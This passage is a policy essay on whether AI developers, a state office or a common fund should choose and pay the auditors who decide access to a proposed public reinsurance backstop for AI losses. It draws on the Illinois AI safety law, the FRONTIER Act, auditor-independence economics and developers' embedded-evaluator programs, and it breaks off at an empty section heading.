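# Who should choose and pay the auditors that decide access to public AI reinsurance

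## How a public AI reinsurance scheme would use audits

Public reinsurance for artificial intelligence (AI) is a proposed scheme in which private insurers would pay for losses caused by AI systems up to a limit, and the government would pay the rest. The scheme could admit only AI developers that pass an eligibility audit, an outside examination of their safety practices. Auditors would then decide which companies have public money behind them.

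An insurer collects premiums from its customers and pays for the losses their policies cover. One very large loss, or many at once, can ruin an insurer, so insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, from other companies. Reinsurance often starts to pay only when a loss reaches a certain size, called the attachment point. If the attachment point is $1 billion, a $3 billion loss costs the insurer $1 billion and the reinsurer $2 billion. In a backstop, the government takes the reinsurer's role by promising to pay losses above the amount that private insurers cover.

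Most of the AI proposals borrow from two American backstops, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism from commercial property policies, and construction projects stalled because lenders required the cover, according to Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026). Congress responded with the 2002 act, which created a program that expires at the end of 2027. By late September 2026 both chambers had passed seven-year extensions but still differed on thresholds, as Rosanes reported in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (2026). The Price-Anderson Act covers nuclear accidents in layers. Traditional insurers pay about the first $500 million and the nuclear industry jointly pays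 about the next $13 billion, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues' *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). The government pays beyond that.

### Why private insurers might not be enough

Insurers set premiums from past losses, but AI has no long record of them. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* points out that the worst losses could also exceed any single insurer's capital and strain reinsurers. Trout and colleagues treat events above roughly $50 billion as nearly uninsurable in conventional markets.

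Developers can buy far less cover than that today. Specialist AI policies stop at $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper by Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had perhaps $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, though Semafor noted that accounts of the figure conflicted. Its rival Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. Anthropic has since warned prospective shareholders that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, Sellers reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026).

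AI losses are hard to insure partly because of their size and partly because many could occur at once. Fire insurance works because houses in different towns rarely burn on the same night, so the premiums from many customers can pay for the few who suffer a loss. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of AI deployments. A defect in one of those models could produce claims from thousands of unrelated businesses at once, and adding more customers does not spread that risk if they all depend on the same model.

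The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whose argument CSIS summarizes, think the worry about a lasting insurance gap is exaggerated. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to grow as it did for cyber insurance. But the new AI policies that support their view have limits in the tens of millions of dollars, so it is unclear what would happen after a loss hundreds of times larger. Allen replies that if Abraham and Sharkey are right, a backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. Even without payouts, though, a guarantee could change how much care a developer takes long before anyone makes a claim.

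### The proposals so far

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, April 2025) proposed three tiers of cover. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models would have to carry private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and federal reinsurance would cover extreme events. Stetler would also use "adaptive eligibility criteria" for oversight, so that the conditions of cover could change with the technology. An eligibility audit is one way to apply such criteria.

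Cristian Trout had proposed a more direct arrangement the year before in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024). The government would indemnify developers, taking on their liability itself instead of reinsuring their insurers. Anyone training a model above a certain amount of computing power would have to participate and pay a fee for each training run, based on its estimated risk. The government would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers, using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. Under the right conditions, honest reporting is each respondent's best strategy if most others are honest too.

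Trout prefers this survey to heavy reliance on inspections. He argues that it should cost less, draw on more private knowledge, and let developers reveal what their secrets imply about risk without revealing the secrets. He concedes that developers have a reason to understate the risk, and suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. The method still depends on the outside experts knowing enough. An expert who has never seen a company's internal records can estimate the danger of a type of model, but will have trouble telling whether that company switched off a safeguard last month, which an auditor with access can check. The scheme could also use both methods, with a survey to set the fee and an audit to decide who may join.

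In the most recent of the main proposals, from CSIS in September 2026, Allen wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop on the Price-Anderson model but introduce it in stages, after a national database of AI incidents has begun to supply the missing loss data. Federal money would cover losses only above the amount covered by the industry's own money, so that insurers and developers would keep a stake in preventing losses. Allen says Trout and colleagues sketched a scheme for AI with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. In their text, though, the $500 million and $13 billion are the nuclear figures. They call the proportions in their own AI diagram illustrative, and nobody has yet worked out at what level of losses an AI backstop should start paying.

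Allen also recommends that governments license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that would assess AI developers. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the IVO idea, sponsored the research. Allen says a government could adopt either the backstop or the licensed auditors without the other. Requiring an audit for access to the backstop would link the two.

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have enacted a public backstop for AI losses, and no bill to create one appears to be before Congress. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a backstop like the terrorism program has the greatest capacity for extreme losses but the weakest near-term political prospects, because no AI disaster has yet forced the government and the industry to agree on one. The terrorism program can cover a cyberattack if the Treasury secretary certifies it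 as an act of terrorism, but it would not cover an accident. CSIS reports that China is building a national system of risk reserves for AI, backed by state-controlled insurers.

### Moral hazard, and what an audit is for

People tend to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. Insurers call this moral hazard, and they limit it by charging riskier customers more and by leaving part of each loss with the customer. Governments have often done neither well. Trout and colleagues describe the American terrorism insurance program as a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard. Nuclear operators paid fees for their federal indemnity, but Trout notes that the government set each fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. An operator therefore could not lower its fee by running the plant more safely.

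Some of this moral hazard exists without any scheme. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so beyond a certain size, a larger disaster costs its shareholders nothing extra. Governments also find it hard to refuse help to victims or to an industry that the economy depends on, and everyone knows it. Trout concludes that the state already acts as an unpaid insurer, and that a formal program might reduce moral hazard by comparison. The argument holds only if the state gets something in return for its promise. It can charge a price and set conditions, such as a minimum standard of security against model theft.

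The eligibility audit exists to enforce the conditions. If officials first check compliance after a disaster, when they are deciding whether to pay, the harm is already done and a refusal would hurt the victims as much as the developer. An audit before the loss gives the developer a reason to fix a fault before it causes harm. The law would separately have to settle in advance which events the backstop covers. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion.

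Deeper audits can find more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much confidence an audit supports. At AAL-1, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months testing one system from outside and takes most of the company's statements on trust, at an estimated cost of $300,000 to $600,000. An AAL-2 audit takes months and costs an estimated $1 million or more. The auditor reads internal documents, interviews staff, repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model being audited is the one in use, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceptive. AAL-3 involves several years of full access, enough to catch most concealment, and AAL-4 involves continuous verification designed to detect even determined deception. Either would cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues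 attach "very high uncertainty" to all these estimates, and in January 2026 they judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

### An illustrative scheme

A simple invented scheme makes the incentives easier to see. All its numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true chance of a $20 billion AI loss. The scheme leaves out the premium and the layer of joint industry money that a real one would probably include.

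| Feature | Illustrative figure |
|---|---|
| Developers in the scheme | 5 |
| Licensed auditors | 4 |
| Audits | 2 AAL-2 audits per developer per year, at $1 million each |
| Total spending on audits | $10 million a year |
| Possible loss | $20 billion, with a 1% chance each year at each developer |
| Insurers pay | The first $1 billion |
| State pays | The remaining $19 billion |

The state covers losses above an attachment point of $1 billion. Its expected cost, which is its share of the loss multiplied by the probability of the loss, is $190 million a year for each developer, or $950 million for all five. The insurers' expected cost is $10 million per developer. Audits cost $2 million per developer, about 1% of the state's expected cost. Two audits a year matches the interval in a federal discussion draft of June 2026, and the number of auditors is small because few are qualified.

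Suppose a safeguard would cost one developer $20 million a year and cut its yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard would reduce the expected loss by $100 million a year, far more than it costs. But $95 million of that saving would go to the state and $5 million to the insurers. Even if the insurers passed on their whole saving through a lower premium, the developer would spend $20 million to get back $5 million. The backstop therefore gives the developer little financial reason to buy the safeguard, though it might do so anyway to protect its reputation.

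If the safeguard is a condition of cover, the developer must weigh its $20 million cost against losing protection with an expected value of up to $190 million a year. The protection is worth less to a company that would go bankrupt long before paying $19 billion, though customers and lenders may still insist on it. The safeguard is worth buying if the audit is strict, but a lenient audit lets the developer keep the cover without spending the $20 million, which is ten times what it spends on audits.

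A false pass is the approval of a developer that does not meet the requirements. In the invented scheme, it commits the public to at least $190 million a year in expected payments, plus another $190 million a year for each additional percentage point of risk at the unsafe developer. The victims' injuries are additional, and money may not repair them. A wrongful refusal, the rejection of a developer that meets the requirements, costs the treasury nothing directly. It harms the developer and the customers who wait longer for its products, but another audit for $1 million might correct the mistake within months.

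In most cases, a false pass is therefore probably a much worse error than a wrongful refusal, but a refusal protects the public only if it changes what the developer does. A developer without cover might carry on as before, now outside the scheme's rules, and the government might still feel obliged to pay after a disaster. Compulsory insurance of the kind Stetler proposes would help, provided the law stopped uninsured developers from operating.

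The errors also differ in who notices them. A developer that is wrongly failed knows it has met every requirement and will appeal. A developer with a false pass has no reason to complain, and a disaster is unlikely to expose the error. If the chance of disaster is 1% a year, about 90% of such developers would go ten years without one. Across all five developers, assuming their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a decade is roughly 40%, so an auditor could approve unsafe companies for a whole career without a disaster on its record.

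Some false passes would happen however auditors are chosen and paid, because an honest, competent AAL-2 auditor can still miss what a developer deliberately hides. Only a deeper audit makes these less likely. Other false passes happen because the auditor tests too little, accepts a weak explanation or decides not to report a fault. These depend much more on who chose the auditor, who pays, and what the auditor stands to lose by being wrong.

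## What makes an auditor independent

An auditor is independent of a developer if the developer cannot improperly influence the auditor's verdict. A developer could do so through five powers: choosing the auditor, paying it, setting the scope of the audit and the auditor's access, dismissing the auditor or declining to rehire it, and controlling publication of the result. A developer can hold all five powers over an audit firm even if the firm is a separate company. The law can give each power to a different party, so a rule about who pays the auditor does not determine who chooses it.

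In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo split audit quality into two probabilities, the chance that an auditor discovers a fault and the chance that it reports a fault it has discovered. She used the second to measure independence. If an auditor finds 60% of serious faults and reports half of those, its report includes only 30% of the serious faults. Who chooses, pays and rehires the auditor mostly affects whether it reports what it finds. The audit's scope and the auditor's access affect whether it finds faults at all, and whoever controls publication decides who learns of them.

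Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) define independence more narrowly. In *Outsider Oversight*, they compare audit systems in fields from finance to health care, and count selection, pay and rotation as matters of independence but treat scope, access and disclosure as separate parts of the design. For a backstop, whether the rules cover all six matters more than which ones count as independence, because a developer that loses control over one can use another to influence the audit.

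### Scope, access and publication

A developer can influence a verdict without pressuring the auditor, by limiting what the audit covers. If its staff use a model with a safeguard switched off, and the audit covers only the public product, even a scrupulous auditor will pass it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that AI developers have limited what outside evaluators could see and demanded very fast results.

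Developers have legitimate reasons to control some access, since a leak could expose trade secrets or the model itself. A contract can set the limits beforehand. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), clear access rights make it harder for a developer to restrict a review once it has started, or to stop evaluators from following up a worrying finding. Too much developer control over the evaluators' notes and records could also undermine the review.

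Kalkar and colleagues propose that the auditor list in advance what it needs. An oversight body would decide whether the request was proportionate, and an arbitrator would settle disputes. They would also let an auditor report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. A public reinsurance backstop would have to refuse cover after such a finding, because otherwise a developer could do better by withholding a damaging record than by handing it over.

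Publication can go wrong even after a thorough audit. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its algorithms. Raji and colleagues cite the conflicting reports of that audit as an example of what can happen when the audited company manages publication. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access, but Kalkar and colleagues describe tensions over what those evaluators may publish.

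Secrecy would also let a developer commission several audits and submit only the most favorable one. If each of the four auditors in the illustrative scheme has an independent 20% chance of passing an unsafe developer by honest mistake, the chance that at least one passes it is 59%. The real figure would probably be lower, because auditors who use similar methods would tend to make the same mistakes. Even so, four audits would cost at most $4 million, while the missing safeguard would cost $20 million a year. Auditors could prevent this by sending every result, and notice of every abandoned audit, directly to the scheme's administrator.

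### Choosing and paying are separate powers

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), can require an outside expert, known as a "skilled person", to review a firm. Kalkar and colleagues explain that the firm pays whether the FCA or the firm itself appoints the expert.

A levy can change who pays an auditor directly without changing who chooses it. If every developer pays into a common fund, but the fund pays whichever licensed auditor each developer selects, an auditor that wants the work must still please the developer. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool their money, on the ground that financial dependence undermines oversight. Pooling would do little about that dependence if each company still picked its own assessor. Kalkar and colleagues want to change both payment and selection,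 with companies paying into a fund whose administrator assigns the auditors.

| | Audited company pays directly | Common fund pays |
|---|---|---|
| Audited company chooses | The usual arrangement for paid AI evaluations | A levy with free choice of auditor |
| Someone else chooses | An FCA review in which the regulator appoints | The fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose |

A well-known experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, changed selection and payment together, so its results cannot show how much each matters alone.

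A company can also keep paying its overseers while giving up the power to dismiss them. Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust, which began with $130 million for six years. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and trustees with fixed terms must consent before a contract ends. Meta therefore cannot dismiss a member on its own over a ruling it dislikes, though Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust.

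### When leniency pays

In DeAngelo's account, an auditor might keep quiet about a fault to protect future fees. A new auditor has to spend time learning how a client works, and changing auditors disrupts the client too. The current auditor can therefore charge somewhat more than its continuing costs, and it loses that profit if the client leaves. Firms may even bid below cost for a first audit to win the later ones. DeAngelo argued that the bias comes from the profit the auditor still expects to make, not from the cheap first bid, because the money lost on that bid is gone whatever the auditor reports.

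A simple inequality captures the choice. Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault and is deciding whether to pass the developer anyway. Leniency pays when

d × F > p × L

Here d is how much leniency raises the auditor's chance of keeping the client, and F is the value of the future fees. p is the chance that someone discovers the false pass, and L is the resulting loss to the auditor.

In the illustrative scheme, each developer spends $2 million a year on audits, so five years of work is worth $10 million. If leniency raises the chance of keeping the client from 40% to 90%, d is 0.5 and the auditor gains $5 million on average. If p is 2% and L is $50 million, its expected loss is $1 million, so an auditor that cared only about money would pass the developer.

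Back-checks, in which someone else re-examines the same facts, can make honesty more profitable than a false pass. If they raise p, the chance that a false pass is exposed, to 20%, the expected loss becomes $10 million, which is more than the auditor gains from the false pass. With these figures, the expected loss equals the gain when p is 10%. If only a disaster could expose a false pass, the scheme's 1% yearly risk would make p about 5% over five years, which is too low even if investigators traced every disaster back to the auditor.

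The inequality also shows why it can matter more who chooses the auditor than who pays it. If a state office assigns auditors at random and ignores their past verdicts, d falls to zero, and leniency wins the auditor no future work, whoever pays the fee. If a levy funds the audit but the developer still chooses the auditor, d stays at 0.5. A scheme could raise L instead, but with p at 2% the loss would have to exceed $250 million, and an auditor cannot lose more than it owns.

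Strictly, F should include only the profit the auditor would lose, not its whole fee. An auditor that could earn 80% of the money by moving the same staff to other work would lose $2 million, and each side of the inequality would then equal $1 million. A shortage of AI auditors might therefore protect independence a little, because an auditor that loses a client can soon find other work for its staff.

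Selling consulting to the developer has the opposite effect. If the developer also buys advice that will bring the auditor $20 million in future profit, F rises to $30 million. Leniency is then worth $15 million to the auditor, more than the $10 million it expects to lose by being lenient, even with back-checks. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars American financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise bar AI verifiers from selling advice or repair work to the companies they evaluate.

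The inequality leaves out other reasons an auditor might be honest. Some auditors would report a dangerous fault at a loss because it is the norm in their profession, or because they think it right. Concern for their reputation with other clients might also keep them honest. DeAngelo argued that large audit firms have more reason to be honest, since a scandal puts more of their fees at risk. That holds when clients want a strict auditor who will reassure investors, but a developer that mainly wants access to the backstop may prefer an auditor known to be lenient.

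Friendship can bias an auditor's verdict even when no money is involved. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators who often share social circles with developers' staff and have similar ideas about which AI risks matter. The inequality doesn't capture this influence, because people can go easy on a friend without noticing and so never weigh one sum against another. It also leaves out the value of access, which a researcher may want as badly as a fee. And it treats the audit firm as one person, when the partner in charge may earn a bonus for keeping the client while the firm's other owners bear most of the loss.

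### Existing independence rules

Conrad Stosz and colleagues published AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations of AI, in 2025. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, recommends it as a basis for contracts. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the standard's conditions include adequate technical access, computing power and time, as well as control over the scope, methods and presentation of the results. Adequate access means at least being free to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally being able to see its internal workings.

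AEF-1 also bars payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It says that anyone who directly owns shares in the evaluated company, or whose immediate family does, should take no part in the evaluation.

The rule on payment prevents a bonus for a pass, but Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still hope for more work from the same client. They would therefore also limit how much an audit firm may depend on any one client. In other fields, the benchmark is typically 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. They are unsure what the limit should be for AI, and suggest that it may have to be higher because there are so few frontier developers.

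In the illustrative scheme, a firm that audited all five developers would still get 20% of its audit fees from each. A firm with a single $2 million client would need $20 million in total income to meet the 10% limit, twice what all five developers together spend on audits. A large accounting or security company could easily meet the limit with its other business, but the AI team writing the report might still depend on one client's fees.

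Brundage and colleagues propose stricter independence requirements at higher levels of assurance. AAL-1 requires little more than standard conflict-of-interest disclosures. AAL-2 also requires auditors to have a range of clients, publish their terms of engagement, and observe cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit.

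Taken alone, the AAL-3 payment rule would seem to allow a levy that left each developer free to choose its auditor, so that d stayed at 0.5. It would also forbid the state from picking the auditor while the developer paid the bill, although d could then be zero. A scheme that could take only one power from developers, either choosing the auditor or paying it, should probably take the power to choose.

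Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies pick their own auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries. They list insurers, funds run by regulators, business customers in high-stakes sectors and levies on the industry as alternative sources of money. They don't recommend any of these yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

### Hard cases

Suppose an auditor charges a fixed $1 million whatever it finds, and the client decides after each audit whether to hire it again. This contract meets the AEF-1 rule on payment. The fee gives the auditor no reason to favor a pass, but the prospect of being rehired does, so the auditor is not independent. A term of several years that the client could not cut short would help, as long as the contract could not be renewed.

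An auditor that takes no money from AI companies can still depend on them for access. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of AI agents, has accepted no funding from AI companies and takes no donations from employees of frontier companies. But the companies give it access to their models and large numbers of free tokens, the units in which they measure model use. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators who need access to future models may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead companies to withdraw it. Their warning is not evidence that METR has softened a finding.

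Adan and colleagues distinguish between resources that a provider can withdraw at will and those it cannot. They count a charitable grant as the evaluator's own for as long as it lasts, but a company's credits only partly so. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR ran its early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements, with no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found, and the pilots should not be regarded as audits. A backstop could give every licensed auditor a legal right of access, but if the developer chose which licensed auditor to admit, METR would still depend on the developer's goodwill.

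An independent auditor must also have no stake of its own in the verdict. Suppose the state chooses the auditor, a levy covers its fee, and the law guarantees access and publication, but the lead auditor owns $2 million of the developer's stock. The developer has none of the five powers, yet a failed audit that cut the share price by 10% would cost the lead auditor $200,000. Shares in a rival could tempt an auditor to be too harsh.

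AEF-1 would exclude this shareholder from the audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly but let other team members disclose theirs instead, because so many AI experts own such shares that a complete ban might leave too few auditors. They also point out that former employees of private companies may be unable to sell quickly, and that an ordinary index fund can contain shares in an AI developer. Up to $19 billion of public money can depend on a verdict, so the stricter rule seems better for anyone who can change that verdict. Shareholders with rare skills could still answer narrow technical questions for the team.

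A state agency can meet all these conditions and still lean toward approval. Suppose the ministry that promotes the national AI industry also does the audits. No developer can choose it, dismiss it or cut its budget, and its officials own no shares. But each refusal slows the industry the ministry is trying to expand. Adan and colleagues' definition of independence would not rule out this ministry, since it covers only undue influence from developers and from whoever supplies the computing power and access. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free of political influence, and suggest that several governments could appoint the board of the body that oversees the auditors.

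Moving the audits to the finance ministry would change the bias without removing it. The ministry would have to pay the $19 billion after a disaster, so it would have a reason to be strict, and perhaps to refuse developers that deserved to pass. An insurer responsible for the first $1 billion would have a weaker version of the same motive. Ideally, whoever chose the auditor would lose from a false pass and gain nothing from a wrongful refusal, but none of these candidates fits exactly.

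## Auditors chosen and paid by the developer

Illinois, the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers' safety practices, lets each developer hire its own auditor, and the main federal bill would do the same. Neither measure deals with public reinsurance, but a government offering it would probably start with the audits that developers already had to undergo. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls the developer's power to select and pay its certifier a key design flaw in such laws, and proposes requiring developers to buy insurance instead.

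### The Illinois audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. The state senate had passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). California and New York already had similar laws, but neither requires an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An early version of New York's RAISE Act required one, but legislators removed the clause before the bill became law.

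The Illinois audits begin in 2028. They apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that a company that skips its audit can be fined as much as $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check whether the company has obeyed the act, mainly by publishing a safety framework and following it. The framework must cover certain subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects unreleased models from theft. But the company sets its own danger thresholds, so a company that promises little and keeps its promises can pass. That would be a serious weakness in an eligibility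 audit, because the state needs to know whether the safeguards are good enough for it to share the risk.

To protect the auditor's independence, the act bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the company from making any payment depend on the result. The act doesn't define "financial interest". An audit firm that owned the developer's shares would clearly have one. It is less clear that a firm selling the developer a large amount of advice would, since the act doesn't separately ban consulting. The ban on financial interests applies to the audit firm, while individual auditors' conflicts only have to appear in the report, so a lead auditor with $2 million of the developer's stock might be able to disclose the shares and carry on.

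The company must give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, but it can restrict note-taking, forbid copying and require the work to be done on its premises. These restrictions protect real secrets. They also make a later back-check harder, because the first auditor may have kept little evidence for the second to examine.

The company receives the finished report and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the redacted copy to two state offices. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removes. State officials who ask to see the report also get the redacted version. A company could not lawfully hide that it had failed, but officials might struggle to tell whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or the reason for the failure.

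No state office approves the auditor beforehand. The act requires "demonstrated competence", including experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and the company first judges whether an auditor meets this requirement. The act also lets a company that disliked its auditor in 2028 hire a different one in 2029.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in committee. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19 and said the full text would follow, so the July rules may change.

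The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a "large" frontier developer to hire a third party for a yearly compliance audit. The audit rules closely follow those of Illinois, including the bans on financial interests and on fees that depend on the result. A developer is "large" if it has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire an IVO, a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

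The compliance auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework. The IVO also assesses whether the framework and the safeguards are adequate, which is much closer to what a backstop would need. But under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Public reinsurance would need its own standard, because a model that brought its users $10 billion a year in benefits could meet the bill's test and still cost the backstop $190 million a year in expected payments, as an unsafe developer does in the illustrative scheme.

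To get a license, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods and its staff's qualifications. An under secretary of commerce may grant the license only after finding every part of the plan adequate. The rules for IVOs do not include the bans on financial interests and result-dependent fees. Instead, the under secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write conflict-of-interest rules, which could be stricter or weaker than those bans.

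The bill goes furthest in limiting the developer's control over reporting. The IVO decides how often to report, at least every six months, and sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so a developer could not commission several assessments and submit only the most favorable. The developer would still prepare and redact the public version, but officials could challenge the redactions and read the full report on request. The bill is less clear about whether officials would see the full compliance audit. One clause gives them only a redacted copy, while another requires the developer to send the under secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

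| Power | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the auditor | Developer | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Paying it | Developer, but not according to the result | Same as Illinois | Developer, under rules still to be written |
| Scope and access | Developer writes the framework and can restrict notes and copying | Same, but the auditor also gets access to staff and systems | IVO follows its licensed plan, and its report must describe any limits on access |
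| Dismissing it | No restriction | No restriction | No restriction |
| Publication | Developer redacts and publishes | Developer redacts and publishes | Government gets the report when the developer does, and can dispute redactions |

The table shows that the safeguards for IVOs take away much of the developer's control over scope, access and publication. The developer still chooses its auditor, though licensing narrows the choice. No rule in the verification section stops a developer from replacing an IVO after a bad report. The dismissal would look suspicious because the government would already have the report, but the next IVO would still know that the last one was replaced after criticizing the developer.

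The main penalty a lenient IVO would face is losing its license. The under secretary must revoke the license on finding that a model the IVO verified falls short of the standard, unless the IVO shows that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer's failure to make the fix was to blame. The verification section sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for developers but none for IVOs. It also shields IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic losses.

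The illustrative scheme gives a rough idea of how well the threat would work. Its four auditors share $10 million a year, so an average auditor earns $2.5 million, or $12.5 million over five years. A lenient verdict is worth $5 million in expected future fees, so the threat of losing $12.5 million outweighs it only if the chance of discovery is above 40%. An auditor that worked for all five developers would have $50 million to lose, so the chance would only need to be above 10%. For an auditor with a single client, it would need to be above 50%, so the threat is weakest for the auditors that depend most on one developer. Counting profit instead of fees does not change these thresholds if the profit margin is the same for every client, because the gain and the loss shrink by the same proportion.

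The under secretary could raise the chance of discovery by ordering back-checks. The bill lets the government order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. But these assessments are optional, and if the under secretary tells the developer to obtain one, nothing in the bill stops the developer from choosing who does it. The under secretary could avoid this problem by ordering a particular IVO to write the report, which the bill also seems to allow.

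The escape clause gives an IVO that wants to protect its license a reason to report every fault it can think of, in case one later matters. Officials might find such a report useful, but access to a backstop must be either granted or refused, and someone would have to decide which of 40 listed weaknesses should disqualify a developer from cover.

People who work on auditing disagree about how far the bill goes. Nat Purser, the U.S. policy director at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, praised its "strong auditing provisions" in a statement on Capitol Releases but asked for improvements. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, called the bill a meaningful step forward but argued that without records made at the time and truly independent verification, oversight would begin too late. The two views are compatible because the bill would give auditors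 much better information than they have now but leave them dependent on their clients for work.

### When a certificate is worth money

Developers get no direct reward for passing the Illinois audit or the FRONTIER assessment. A bad result brings embarrassment and closer attention from officials, and in an emergency the federal government could suspend a model. Some state proposals attach a legal benefit to approval, which makes their audits more like an eligibility audit.

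California's SB 813 would have protected developers from certain lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organization accredited by the state attorney general. The bill failed in the 2026 session, though AI Frontiers expects similar proposals to return. Connecticut's new AI law creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

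Rewarding certification makes an auditor's leniency more valuable to the developer. Suppose two approved IVOs charge the same fee and their certificates carry the same weight in court. A developer that cares only about its legal defense will choose the one that asks for fewer changes to its product. The Connecticut pilot could show whether companies behave this way, but only if the state records which IVOs they approach as well as which they hire. Otherwise, a company that talked to all five and picked the most lenient would look the same as one that picked at random.

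### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the largest developers already voluntarily give outside evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publication rights.

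METR is like a bank examiner in the access it gets, but not in how it is selected. An examiner works for a government agency, and a bank that dislikes the findings cannot hire a different agency. Anthropic chose to admit METR and can still withhold access, though it pays METR no fee.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. An assessor can refuse a delay, but one that hopes to be invited back has a reason to agree. Using four assessors makes it harder for OpenAI to hide a problem by falling out with one of them, but it also means that a fault could fall outside all four scopes.

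Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, develops tools for studying the inner workings of AI models. In 2025 it took investment from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. The Illinois and FRONTIER bans cover only financial interests between an auditor and the company it audits, so they would not apply to an auditor's financial tie to that company's rival.

Both arrangements remain voluntary, and each company can eventually decline to renew them, whatever notice the contracts require. The risk of bad publicity gives the evaluators some protection. Anthropic would find it embarrassing to expel METR after a critical report, and probably less embarrassing to let an agreement with a little-known evaluator lapse. Neither company stands to lose public cover over what the evaluators write. A developer that could lose its cover over a bad report might become much less willing to let evaluators publish freely.

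### The argument for letting developers choose

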